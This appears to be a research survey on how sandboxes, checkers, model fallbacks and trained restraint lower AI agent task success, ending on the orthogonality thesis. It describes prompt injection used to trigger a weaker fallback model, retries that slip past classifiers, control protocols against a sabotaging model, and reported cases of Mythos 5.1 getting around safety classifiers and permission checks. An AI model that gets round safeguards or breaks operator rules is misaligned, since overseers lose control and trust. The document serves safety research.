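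These scores include the benefit of having a fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured Fable 5's accuracy at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. On Vals AI's overall index, the difference was only 0.22 points, because most of its tasks didn't trigger the classifiers.

The Boundary-Bench logs show a similar benefit for agents. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in about 221 of its 801 trials, and only seven trials ended in a refusal. Claude Opus 5 had no fallback in these runs, and 39 of its 801 trials ended in a refusal. The fallback probably kept many of Fable 5's flagged trials from ending that way, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 have different classifiers, so the counts don't show exactly how many.

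Falling back to a weaker model can also expose the agent to some of that model's other weaknesses. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Files and web pages can also trigger a fallback, so an attacker might in principle plant text about malware to bring in the weaker model, then try to manipulate it. A complete estimate of a fallback's drawbacks would include this risk as well as lower task success.

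### OpenAI's extra checks

OpenAI reportedly used a similar fallback earlier in 2026, sending some flagged cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI warned that its classifiers might affect legitimate security work and offered vetted users fewer restrictions. The announcement doesn't mention a change of model. A developer who knew only that classifiers might interfere could easily have mistaken an answer from the weaker model for a poor answer from the stronger one.

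With GPT-5.6, OpenAI made switching to a weaker model optional. A flagged request to one of the stronger models, Sol or Terra, waits while an automated system checks it again. If the answer passes, the original model continues. During the wait, the user can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster, less capable model that doesn't use the extra check. OpenAI says Codex will not silently switch models through this control.

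A user who waits for a successful check loses time but keeps the stronger model. Choosing Luna avoids the wait, but Luna is less capable, with an unrestricted success rate in Boundary-Bench 12 points below Sol's. The formula above estimates the resulting loss, though the same warning about unusual tasks applies. An unattended agent has no user to make this choice, so its developers have to decide in advance how long it should wait and what it should do if the check fails.

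The extra checks can also affect unrelated work. After an account sends many potentially risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily check every request it sends to Sol or Terra. The checks could then delay a security researcher's ordinary spreadsheet task, and under a strict time limit the task could fail even if every request is approved.

In the Boundary-Bench runs, the Codex harness responded to flags more simply, by reconnecting and trying again with the same model. OpenAI's system interrupted 43 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 801 trials with a cybersecurity warning. Work resumed in 25 of these trials, 23 of which passed, and the interruption ended the other 18. The classifier flagged some attempts at a task but not other, identical ones, which helps explain why retrying often worked. For a harmless task, retrying may therefore preserve more success than switching to a weaker model, but it would also give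 a malicious user extra chances to get past the classifier.

### Distrust of the user and distrust of the model

Anthropic and OpenAI built these safeguards mainly to stop people from misusing a powerful model. Anthropic hands biology requests to Opus 5 because that model would be less useful to someone developing a weapon. Control researchers worry instead that the stronger model itself may be working against its operators. They hand suspicious actions to a weaker model because they consider it too limited, or too well understood, to carry out a plot.

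A fallback model that suits one purpose may not suit the other. An older model could know too little biology to help a terrorist but still be able to sabotage code. A small model with detailed knowledge of pathogens might be safe as a trusted replacement in a programming task but a bad choice for answering a malicious user's questions.

The way to recover lost usefulness also depends on whether the danger comes from the user or the model. Anthropic can give a vetted hospital or security firm access to Mythos, because checking the user removes much of the reason for the fallback. If the danger comes from the model, having an honest user doesn't solve the problem, and the operators would need better evidence about the model or a monitor that distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones more accurately.

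The threats can overlap, because a model may work around a safeguard while helping a legitimate user. Anthropic's monitoring found cases of Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks while trying to finish the user's task. These and some related incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A control protocol must also withstand a model that deliberately gets around safeguards and tries to hide it.

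In both uses, the loss in task success depends on how often the monitor hands over a task and how much worse the result is on those tasks. Fable's rates cannot be reused for a control monitor, because Fable's classifiers mainly detect sensitive subjects, while a control monitor detects suspicious behaviour. An ordinary accounting task might never trigger Fable's classifiers but could trigger a control monitor if the agent made an unexplained transfer.

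The handover may reduce task success more when the operators distrust the stronger model. When Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable, it can build on Fable's earlier work, because the fallback doesn't imply that this work is dangerous. A trusted model that takes over from a model suspected of sabotage may need to inspect everything or start again. But a control protocol can replace a single action and then return to the stronger model, while Claude's apps stay on the weaker one for the rest of the conversation. Which approach fails more tasks would depend on how often the monitor intervenes and how much of the earlier work the weaker model can safely use.

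## Restrictions the agent is told or trained to keep

A sandbox, a checker or a fallback works whether or not the agent cooperates. A company can also write a rule into the agent's instructions, or train the model to follow it by default. The agent can still break such a rule, so an experimenter has to count both the tasks it finishes and the rules it breaks.

### Rules written into the instructions

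*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested web agents on 375 tasks in three business applications, including the software platform GitLab and a customer database. Each task has about eight rules on average. One rule requires the agent to ask before deleting a customer record, and another requires it to keep new code repositories private even if the user wants them public. The agent sees the relevant rules at every step.

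The completion rate is the share of tasks in which the agent passes all the success checks. Completion under policy, like the safe success rate that Sah and colleagues measured, is the share in which it also breaks no rule. Three agents built on GPT-4o averaged a completion rate of 24.3% and completion under policy of 15.0%, so they broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed.

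The nine-point gap consists of tasks that an agent finished while breaking a rule. It doesn't show how much the rules reduce task success, because the agent could often have finished the same task without breaking the rule. For instance, the simulated user always approves when an agent asks for consent, so asking first wouldn't have made the agent fail the task. Measuring the reduction would require a second run without the rules.

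Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while the completion rate that ignores policy hardly changed. Levy and colleagues suggest that agents struggle to reason about several constraints at once. That may be true, but the decline could be much the same if each rule were simply another chance to fail. An agent that kept each rule 85% of the time, independently, would keep all of six rules only 38% of the time.

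*SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer agent, GPT-5.4 mini, on part of the benchmark. The agent completed 17.5% of tasks, and 14.2% without violating a policy. With a library of skills learned from earlier successes, failures and rule violations, those figures rose to 38.9% and 31.3%. In both cases, about four fifths of the finished tasks were free of violations, which is better than the 62% for the 2024 agents. The scoring differs, though, because the older study counted a task as finished if any of three attempts succeeded.

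*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on customer records. On its rule-bound tasks, agents kept all the prohibitions in 91.2% of 2,640 trials but met every requirement of the task in only 66.8%. In 644 of the 876 failures, the agent broke no prohibition. Some of those agents may have been too cautious, and others may have got the work wrong.

*HarmonyGuard* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with and without a reminder of the rules. It tested an undefended agent, an agent with a defensive prompt, and an agent whose reasoning a second agent reviewed and corrected. On the consent rules of ST-WebAgentBench, they completed 3.4%, 3.8% and 4.7% of tasks, respectively, without violating policy. This rate also rose slightly for the other two kinds of rule tested. However, success was so low that it had little room to fall, and because the measure gives no credit for completions that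 break rules, it can't show how many of those a restriction removed.

### A model trained to use less authority

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to finish each task using no more authority than the task requires. The agent worked at a command line and with services connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

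Software outside the model gives each action six scores between 0 and 1. They cover changing files or data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting effects. The software scores the action before it runs, from the command itself, and again afterwards, from what changed. It keeps the higher score on each dimension, and then the highest score over the whole task. Each task also has a reviewed limit for each dimension, so that

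excess authority = max(authority used − authority the task needs, 0)

for each of the six. Suppose the user asks the agent to read a bug report and suggest a fix. If the agent edits the program, and the edit scores 0.5 for changing files, the excess is 0.5 even if the fix is correct. The same edit would produce no excess in a task that required it.

The score also counts blocked commands. They do no damage, but they show that the agent tried to use authority the task didn't call for. The score therefore measures the agent's own restraint rather than how well the sandbox works.

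During training, the model received a reward of 0.60 for success and up to 0.20 for gathering the necessary evidence. Excess authority reduced the reward, and blocked actions reduced it by 0.75 times their severity. A blocked action with a severity of 1 would therefore cancel 0.75 of the 0.80 that the model could receive for success and evidence.

Tu and Tu used 1,500 tasks for training, then compared the original and trained models on 500 others, with several attempts at each. "Safe success" means the agent finished the task with enough evidence, left everything in the required state and triggered no excess-authority event.

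| Result of 2,896 attempts | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 1,864 (64.4%) | 2,852 (98.5%) |
| Success with excess authority | 132 (4.6%) | 23 (0.8%) |
| Failure | 900 (31.1%) | 21 (0.7%) |

Task success rose from 68.9% to 99.3%, so the model's restraint didn't come from refusing to work. Of the 988 additional safe successes, 879 came from finishing more tasks and 109 from using excess authority less often. The training taught the model both to do this kind of work and to do it with less authority. Measuring the penalties' effect on task success would take a second model trained on the same tasks without them. That model might finish slightly more or slightly fewer tasks than the restrained one, and the difference would be the effect. Tu and Tu leave tests that isolate the effect of the excess-authority score to future work.

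The trained model in the table also comes from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of 206 tasks, it reached 97.6% safe success, while the models from the other two runs reached about 86%.

Both models had instructions to use as little authority as possible, but in this environment the instructions made little difference. When Tu and Tu removed the wording about least privilege, the original model's safe success on the 206 tasks fell from 61.7% to 60.9%, and the trained model's stayed at 97.6%. With only a one-line prompt, the trained model still reached 97.4%, though its excess-authority events doubled from about 12 to 24 in 1,648 attempts.

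### The fall of 6.99 points

The restraint didn't carry over by itself to an outside benchmark, ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios offers a tool with ordinary privileges and a more powerful one, either of which can do the job. The ordinary tool sometimes fails temporarily, and the agent can retry it or switch to the other. The trained model used unnecessary privileges in 45.0% of scenarios, compared with 45.2% for the original model.

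Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks. Half were old tasks, to stop it forgetting, and half were new tasks modelled on ToolPrivBench's situations without copying its scenarios. The table shows how often each version of the model used unnecessary privileges on ToolPrivBench.

| Model | No reminder | Told to limit privileges |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| After the first 1,500 tasks | 45.0% | 37.9% |
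| After 400 more tasks | 38.1% | 26.7% |

The extra training cut the number of over-privileged scenarios from 245 to 207, a drop of 6.99 percentage points. Successful scenarios rose from 514 to 533, so the model wasn't just doing less. Its accuracy on a general test of tool selection barely changed, from 83.6% to 83.5%.

Training also made the reminder more effective. The reminder lowered the rate of excessive privilege use by 4 points in the original model, 7 after the first round of training and 11 after the second. A company that used only training or only a reminder would therefore miss some of the benefit of using both. With the best combination, the model still used too much privilege in more than a quarter of scenarios.

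Tu and Tu conclude that this kind of training can't replace permission gates and sandboxes, because it can reduce how often an agent requests unnecessary authority but can't guarantee that it never will. They recommend keeping the external controls and telling the agent clearly what authority its role carries.

### Meta SecAlign and limits around its base model

Meta SecAlign 70B is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore instructions planted in outside text. In one training example from *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), the user asks for a recipe for whatever dish the data names. The data contains the word "omelette" and a stray question about the origins of yoga. Training makes the model more likely to give the omelette recipe and less likely to answer the question about yoga.

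Li, Wen and colleagues ran this model on AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks all require the agent to revise its plan. They also ran the original Llama model with external limits and with two defences that only alter the text the model sees. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool call, and spotlighting marks outside text as untrusted.

| Setup | Form of restriction | Success without attack | Attack success rate |
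|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | None | 10.00% | 11.91% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Told | 5.00% | 9.96% |
| Spotlighting | Told | 10.00% | 14.85% |
| Tool Filter | Enforced | 5.00% | 2.52% |
| CaMeL | Enforced | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Enforced | 3.33% | 0.52% |
| DRIFT | Enforced | 11.67% | 5.89% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Trained | 55.00% | 8.98% |

Meta SecAlign, which is trained to ignore planted instructions, completed 33 tasks. The same base model without that training completed six with no external limit and no more than seven under any limit. Since the base model completed 27 fewer tasks even with no restriction, something besides resistance to planted instructions must have improved in Meta SecAlign. Its lead over the externally limited base model therefore can't all be credited to trained restraint.

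Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues saw a similar jump on AgentDojo, the older benchmark with 97 mostly short tasks, and checked the logs for the reason. The original Llama model often failed to produce a tool call that the software could run, or repeated its calls in a loop. The trained model made these errors less often. They don't know why, since Meta hasn't disclosed all of Llama's earlier training. They found the jump only in this model.

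| Model on AgentDojo | Success before training | Success after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 84.5% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7% | 87.6% | 26.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56.7% | 54.6% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3% | 42.3% | 3.4% | 0.7% |

The other three models are better evidence of how much the restraint reduces task success. Each completed one or two fewer of the 97 tasks, a difference small enough that it could be chance. Qwen3.6-27B is the most informative, because it was good at the tasks to begin with and attacks against it often succeeded. *DefenseComposer* (2026) shows how uninformative a weak model can be. Llama 3.1 8B completed 2 of 40 harmless tasks both before and after the same kind of training, and in one of its failures it wrote out a plan where the software needed a tool call.

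Training loses one or two tasks, fewer than most external limits lose on AgentDojo, but it gives a weaker kind of protection. When attackers used the model's internal calculations to search for an effective wording, they still succeeded against Meta SecAlign 70B in 47.1% of cases on a test of instruction following, compared with 98.1% for the original model. By contrast, CaMeL's fixed plan blocks an unplanned email however the attacker words the request.

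Attack success on AgentDyn fell only from 11.91% to 8.98%, but this may understate the training's effect, because an agent that can't finish the user's task will often fail at the attacker's too. GPT-4o, which completes about as many AgentDyn tasks as Meta SecAlign, carried out the planted instructions in 37.8% of cases.

### One rule told, trained and enforced

No published study appears to have applied one rule by instruction, by training and by enforcement to the same model on the same tasks. AgentDyn's results for Llama include all three methods, but the defences use different rules to pursue the same aim. One repeats the user's request, another removes a tool, and Meta SecAlign was trained to follow a third rule.

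*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes the closest design, a system for writing rules about the order and content of tool calls. It uses the same rules to score an agent's finished work, block its calls and calculate its reward in training. The paper tests blocking on seven models. A mild version, which blocks a forbidden call once but lets it through if the agent tries again, improved compliance in five of them and raised accuracy by an average of 1.9 points. A stricter version, which ends the run after repeated violations, was the worst of the three settings for four of the seven models, because those agents had no chance to recover.

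Elkoussy and Perez trained a different model, Qwen3-4B, and its accuracy rose by 38 points and its compliance by 17.5 points on patterns it hadn't seen in training. We can't tell from the two sets of gains whether training works better than enforcement, because a small model that starts badly has more room to improve. Also, a quarter of the training reward was for correct answers. Most of the rules describe the proper way to do the task, so keeping them helps the agent reach the right answer. A rule that forbids a useful shortcut could make the right answer harder to reach.

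Other studies compare two of the three forms. Tu and Tu varied the instructions and the training but kept the same external software around both models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, trained a company's policy document into the model so that a short identifier could replace it in the prompt. This shortened the prompt by up to 97.3%. However, their aim was to save space, and their policies mostly set out how to process a request.

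AgentDyn's GPT-4o results allow a rough comparison between telling an agent to keep a restriction (prompt sandwiching) and enforcing it (DRIFT). The model completed 38 tasks with prompt sandwiching, up from 32 without it, but attack success fell by less than seven percentage points. DRIFT cut attack success to 0.8%, but it also reduced the number of tasks completed by almost half.

### Whether a trained disposition is a goal

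A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A model that has learned to use little authority may hold this as a final goal, or it may have picked up a habit that produces the same behaviour on familiar tasks. Success rates alone are not enough to tell which.

Consider again an agent that never opens the payroll files. If it has only learned to avoid a folder called "payroll", it will open the same files once somebody renames the folder. If it avoids them because it expects a penalty, it will open them when it is confident that nobody will find out. It might also keep its own hands off the files but ask another agent to summarise them. An agent whose final goal was to leave payroll data alone would do none of these things. It would recognise the data under a new name, plan around it from the start, and accept a slower route or an unfinished task when no other way existed. (A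 goal that nobody should read the data would go further still, and might lead the agent to report a leak.)

An earlier version of the Meta SecAlign training taught the model a different rule from the one intended. Its designers always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks that was often the user's own request, and the model returned an empty answer. It succeeded on 6.2% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 59.8% for the model without this training. Putting about half of the planted instructions at the beginning removed most of the problem. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the newer model to rewrite sentences that contained commands without carrying them out. It did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original Llama model. This is consistent with the newer model having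 learned something closer to the difference between data and instructions.

The evidence from least-privilege training is mixed. The model stayed restrained after the written rule was removed, which suggests that it wasn't merely obeying its prompt. It also showed restraint in families of tasks it wasn't trained on. But all of those tasks used the same surrounding software, and on ToolPrivBench, where a restrained agent would have to retry a failing tool before using a stronger one, the first round of training made no difference. No one tested whether the model would show the same restraint if it believed its actions weren't being recorded.

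Failure to generalise doesn't prove that an agent lacks the goal, because it can have the goal and be bad at achieving it. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), Slutzky, Slor and colleagues argue that safe behaviour is inherently harder to extend to new tasks than unsafe behaviour. For example, if a drone has to fly around a restricted area, moving its destination a few metres barely changes the direct route but can switch the best safe route from one side of the area to the other. They prove that, in a simple class of control problems, a small change in the task can require a much larger change in the safe strategy than in the unsafe one.

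They also trained models, including a language model doing customer-database work, to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. The models learned both teachers' behaviour about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they imitated the safe teacher considerably worse than the unsafe one. So an agent that really aimed at restraint might still choose the wrong tool in an unfamiliar setting, because it couldn't tell what restraint required there. The reminder had a stronger effect on Tu and Tu's trained model, which fits this explanation but would fit equally well if the model had just become better at following such instructions.

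## What the lost tasks have in common and where the cases differ

Sandboxes, permission systems, checkers, fallbacks and trained restraint work in very different ways, but most of the tasks that agents lose to them are lost for one of five reasons. The rule makes the task impossible, the permitted route is longer, the agent wastes effort because it doesn't know the rule, the system refuses a harmless action by mistake, or a less capable model does the work. Each of these problems needs its own remedy. For example, telling an agent the rules doesn't help when the rules make the task impossible.

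### Five causes of a lost task

Impossible tasks are the easiest to identify. Even a perfect agent would have failed seven of the 89 tasks in Boundary-Bench. Someone writing a policy can also rule out a task by accident. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao analysed an AgentCap policy for customer service and found that no agent could delete a customer's record, because the rule about which permissions it needed first conflicted with the rule about which permissions it couldn't combine. Their software found the conflict before any agent ran.

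A detour, meaning a longer route that the policy permits, takes more time and money even when the agent succeeds. Davidovich and colleagues compared successful runs by the same model and harness on the same task. Where the strictest policy blocked the usual solution, successful runs took 36% more time and used 70% more tokens. Where the usual solution still worked, they found no measurable difference. An agent that takes a detour can also fail the task by running out of time or making a mistake.

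Restrictions can cost almost no task success when the permitted route is nearly as short as the alternative. In ToolPrivBench, an ordinary tool can always do the job, though it sometimes needs a retry. When Tu and Tu reminded their further-trained model to limit its privileges, it used unnecessary privileges much less often, yet its successes fell only from 533 to 532 out of 544.

An agent that doesn't know the rule has to search for a route that someone could have told it about. One Boundary-Bench task needs a package for the statistical language R. In 31 of 36 trials, R's main download sites returned an error, and agents then tried other sites until they found that an approved software repository carried the package. The instructions could have named that repository in one sentence.

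CaMeL, the design that fixes its plan in advance, creates a similar problem by hiding data from the planner. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* explains that the planner has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of that output. An ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its format. CaMeL agents performed reasonably well only after the researchers added the formats to the tool descriptions, which has to be done only once for each set of tools.

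An agent that is told about a rule may not act on it. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested labels showing how much authority each tool carries. When an ordinary tool failed, the labels alone often only delayed the agent's use of a riskier one. Combining them with an instruction to use the least privilege raised the share of scenarios completed without a risky tool by up to 32.4 percentage points. The experiment measured whether agents avoided risky tools, so it can't show how much success a sandboxed agent would recover if it knew the rules.

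False denials are the most likely cause of AgentCap's small losses. On InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark, AgentCap lowered success on 51 harmless cases by 3.9 points (two cases) with GPT-4o and 2.0 points (one case) with GPT-5.4. The checkers tested by Sah and colleagues sometimes confused tools for confirming a customer's identity, which the rules allowed, with tools for changing the customer's data. Giving the checker the company's rules reduced such mistakes. With GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the number of episodes with an intervention fell from 81 to 41 out of 150, but task success was about the same without the rules (26.0%) and with them (25.3%), so fewer interventions don't necessarily mean more finished tasks.

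Claude Fable 5's fallback lowers task success because a less capable model takes over the work. Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks become longer and more complex, so a handover should do more harm in a day-long programming job than in a quick question. Outside tests can't show how large this effect is, because the tasks Fable 5 handed over differed from the ones it handled alone.

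### Where the sandbox losses fell

Boundary-Bench allows a partial separation of these causes, because its designers checked which tasks remained possible under the strictest policy. Of the 82 possible tasks, 32 needed a new solution, and success on them fell by 15.8 points. Success on the other 50 fell by 2.0 points. The average has to give each group its proper weight:

average loss = (32 × 15.8 + 50 × 2.0) / 82 = (505.6 + 100) / 82 ≈ 7.4 points

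The 32 tasks make up 39% of the possible tasks but account for about five sixths of the loss (505.6 of the 605.6 in the numerator). The twelve pairs of model and harness had about 218 fewer successes in 2,952 trials, 182 of them on the 32 tasks and 36 on the other 50. Davidovich and colleagues consider the 2.0-point loss on those 50 tasks indistinguishable from chance.

The same method can break down the full loss of 14.3 points across all 89 tasks. The seven impossible tasks make up 8% of the benchmark but account for about 44% of the loss. Tests that rejected valid work account for 8% of the loss. The 32 tasks that needed a new solution account for about 40%, and the 50 whose usual solution still worked account for the remaining 8%.

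On the 32 tasks, agents had to take a longer route and had no warning of the rule that made it necessary. The 15.8 points include both effects, and this calculation can't separate them. Suppose an agent spends twenty minutes trying blocked downloads and forty minutes compiling a program from source, then runs out of time. A warning would have saved the twenty minutes, but the agent might still have run out of time.

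The records of blocked actions don't show whether ignorance of the policy caused the failures either. On the 32 tasks, failed trials had an average of 5.88 blocked actions, compared with 2.20 in successful ones. Ignorance could explain this difference, but an agent that can't find a permitted route will also keep hitting the limits. On the 50 tasks whose usual solution still worked, successful trials had more blocked actions than failed ones (1.04 against 0.67), so hitting a limit there was mostly incidental. Measuring the effect of ignorance would require running the same agents on the same tasks with the policy written into their instructions.

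### Why fewer actions can't improve the best possible result

If a restriction only takes options away, it may seem strange that it could ever help. For an agent that always found the best plan, it couldn't. Let A be the set of plans available without the restriction, and B the smaller set available with it. A plan here includes what the agent would do in response to anything it might discover along the way. If V(p) is the value of the result that plan p produces, then

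if B ⊆ A, the highest V(p) in B ≤ the highest V(p) in A

The best plan in B is also in A, so the best plan in A must be at least as good. The two are equally good if the restriction leaves one of A's best plans available.

Progent's automatic rule changes, for example, never add permitted tool calls, so they can lower the best possible result but not raise it. An expansion that the user approves can raise it again. In their main AgentDojo experiment, Shi and colleagues assumed a user who approved every expansion, which may help explain why task success did not fall there but did in later tests.

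The result depends on the restriction changing only which plans are available. Some safeguards do more than that. A sandbox that stops an attacker from damaging the agent's work also makes some of the remaining plans more valuable. A checker that suggests a better action adds information. A fallback mainly changes which model does the work, rather than which actions are available.

Real agents also don't find the best plan every time. Their success under a restriction depends on two things:

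success = share of tasks still possible × success rate on those tasks

The same restriction can help a weak agent and harm a strong one. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks without a restriction. A shorter list of tools makes 5% of the tasks impossible but removes enough distractions that the agent completes 90% of the rest. Its overall success rises to 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%. An agent that already completed 98% of the tasks would do worse after the same change, because the highest possible success rate has fallen from 100% to 95%.

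### Studies in which fewer tools helped

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested this directly on four models, using 102 calendar, email and file tasks and 100 tools. One task was to move a dentist's appointment to 4 p.m. The agent must search for the appointment to get its ID before it can change the time, but it may create a new appointment instead.

Their filter has a description of what each tool needs and produces. It finds the shortest chain of tools that leads to the goal and shows the agent only the next tool, in this case the search tool. They compared it with simpler filters and with showing the agent every tool.

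| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Success | Wrong tools chosen per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| All tools whose inputs are ready | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| Next tool on the shortest route | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

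Showing the agent one well-chosen tool raised success by 16 points and cut token use by about 90%. The cruder filters also saved tokens but lowered success by up to 22 points. Keyword matching can remove a tool that the task needs while keeping several that merely sound relevant.

The 16-point gain reflects the filter more than the agents. Suresh Babu and Iyer gave the filter the goal and an accurate description of every tool, so it did most of the planning, and an agent that sees only one tool has little left to decide. The tools also returned prepared answers and never failed unexpectedly. Nearly three quarters of the gain came from one older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose success rate rose from 48% to 94%. The rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Pro Preview rose from 83% to 100%. The other two models completed every task even when they could see all 100 tools, so the filter could only lower their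 costs.

*How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools* reports a smaller improvement on more realistic work. GitHub cut the default list for its coding agent in the VS Code editor from 40 built-in tools to 13 and added a system that predicts which others the agent will need. Success rose by 2 to 5 percentage points on benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified, with both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the full list, the agent had sometimes ignored instructions, misused tools or called tools it didn't need.

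However, GitHub put the other 27 tools into four groups that the agent can still open, so the agent sees a shorter list but can do almost everything it could before. This is good evidence that a long list of tools distracts agents, but much weaker evidence that forbidding the tools would help.

Removing tools completely can be harmless if the agent doesn't need them. In *Eta Given Delta* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex investigated software faults with access to system logs, team discussions and feature specifications. Removing the discussions and specifications didn't significantly change its accuracy over 25 runs, but removing the logs as well lowered it noticeably. A company that knows which tools its tasks need could therefore remove the rest with little or no loss in task success. On AgentDyn, Tool Filter predicted which tools were needed from the user's request and removed some that the agent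 needed later.

### The cases side by side

The table below collects the main measurements. Where the result covers several models, it gives the range.

| Case | What is restricted | Does the agent know? | Loss of success | Rise in cost | Main kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-Bench, strictest policy | Privileges, files and network | No | 7.1 to 18.3 points | 16% to 167% in dollars | Impossible tasks, then detours and ignorance |
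| CaMeL on AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | Steps outside a fixed plan | Planner commits before seeing data | About 25 points | Tokens up 7.4-fold | Tasks made impossible by a faulty plan |
| CaMeL on AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | Steps outside a fixed plan | Planner commits before seeing data | 45 points | Not reported | Tasks made impossible by a missing step |
| AgentCap on AgentDojo | Tool calls and their arguments | Partly; sees permitted purposes and reasons for denials | 3.1 to 7.2 points | Under 0.2 milliseconds per check | Probably false denials |
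| Triad-Safety on τ-bench | Actions that break company rules | Yes | From a 0.6-point gain to a 3.4-point loss | Tokens up 2.0- to 2.8-fold | Little clear loss; mostly extra spending |
| Fable 5 instead of Mythos 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Requests on flagged subjects | User sees a notice in Anthropic's apps | 3.7 points | Not reported | Work by a less capable model |
| Reminder on ToolPrivBench, further-trained Qwen3.5-4B | Unnecessary privileges | Yes | 0.2 points | Not reported | Hardly any loss |
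| Training against planted instructions, Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo | Obeying instructions in outside text | Trained to comply | 2.1 points | Not reported | Too small to tell from chance |
| Least-privilege training, Qwen3.5-4B | Unnecessary authority | Told and trained | Gain of 30.4 points | Not reported | Hidden by training on the tasks themselves |

The restrictions shouldn't be ranked by these losses, because an agent can't lose more than its starting success rate. GLM-4-9B started with only 4.9 points on retail tasks, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol started with 83.9 on Boundary-Bench.

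The choice of tasks can matter as much as the restriction, as CaMeL's two results show. Boundary-Bench would also have shown a larger loss if Terminal-Bench had contained fourteen tasks that needed protected folders instead of six. The same problem affects measures of overhead, even when they use the same unit. According to Davidovich and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that it used 2.8 times the usual number of tokens, but it used 7.4 times the usual number in the DRIFT paper's tests.

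The cases also differ in what counts as success. If a company enforced the rules in the web-agent tests by Levy and colleagues, the ordinary completion rate could fall by more than a third, but every lost completion would have broken a rule. A benchmark that never counted those completions as successes would show no loss.

The restrictions also protect against different things. Fable 5 loses 3.7 points to safeguards against people who want help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, while AgentCap's losses come from protection against planted instructions. Even if two restrictions caused the same loss on the same tasks, a company would still need to know which harms each one prevented.

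## Whether these costs tell us anything about restricted goals

Most of the studies above imposed a limit on an agent from outside and counted how many fewer tasks it completed. An agent could instead have the limit as one of its own goals. If holding certain goals makes an agent less capable, then intelligence and goals are less independent than many AI safety researchers believe. The sandbox measurements can't settle this, but they bear on a related question about competition between agents.

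### Versions of the orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an agent of nearly any intelligence could in principle have nearly any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, because he pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, so a brilliant planner could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom argues that an agent might plan superbly yet be unable to grasp moral truths, even if there are some that every fully rational being would obey.

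He allows exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated motives, and an agent with an urgent wish to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long. He also says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal would be easy.

In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with nearly any final goal as long as the goal isn't hopelessly complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He excludes hopelessly complex goals because an agent that needed five years each time it checked its goal could not function. A goal such as "finish the task without using the network" easily meets both conditions.

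Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that, for any given goal, some possible agent would pursue it. The strong form adds that the agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated. Under the strong form, building an agent whose goal is to make paperclips should involve no difficulty beyond working out how to make them.

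Evidence that restrictions reduce task success can hardly count against the weak form, because an agent that completes a quarter fewer tasks under a restriction still exists and still completes tasks. Such evidence could more easily count against the strong form, which rules out a certain kind of loss.

### The paid outsider

Arbital explains the strong form with a thought experiment. Aliens offer you a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip you make. You don't care about paperclips for their own sake, but you would have no trouble planning how to make them. You would compare factories, buy wire and remember to eat. If you can do this for money, an equally able agent should be able to do it because it wants paperclips.

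For a goal G, let P(G) be the success of an agent that someone pays to pursue G, and let H(G) be the success of an equally able agent that holds G as a final goal. The strong form predicts that

H(G) ≥ P(G)

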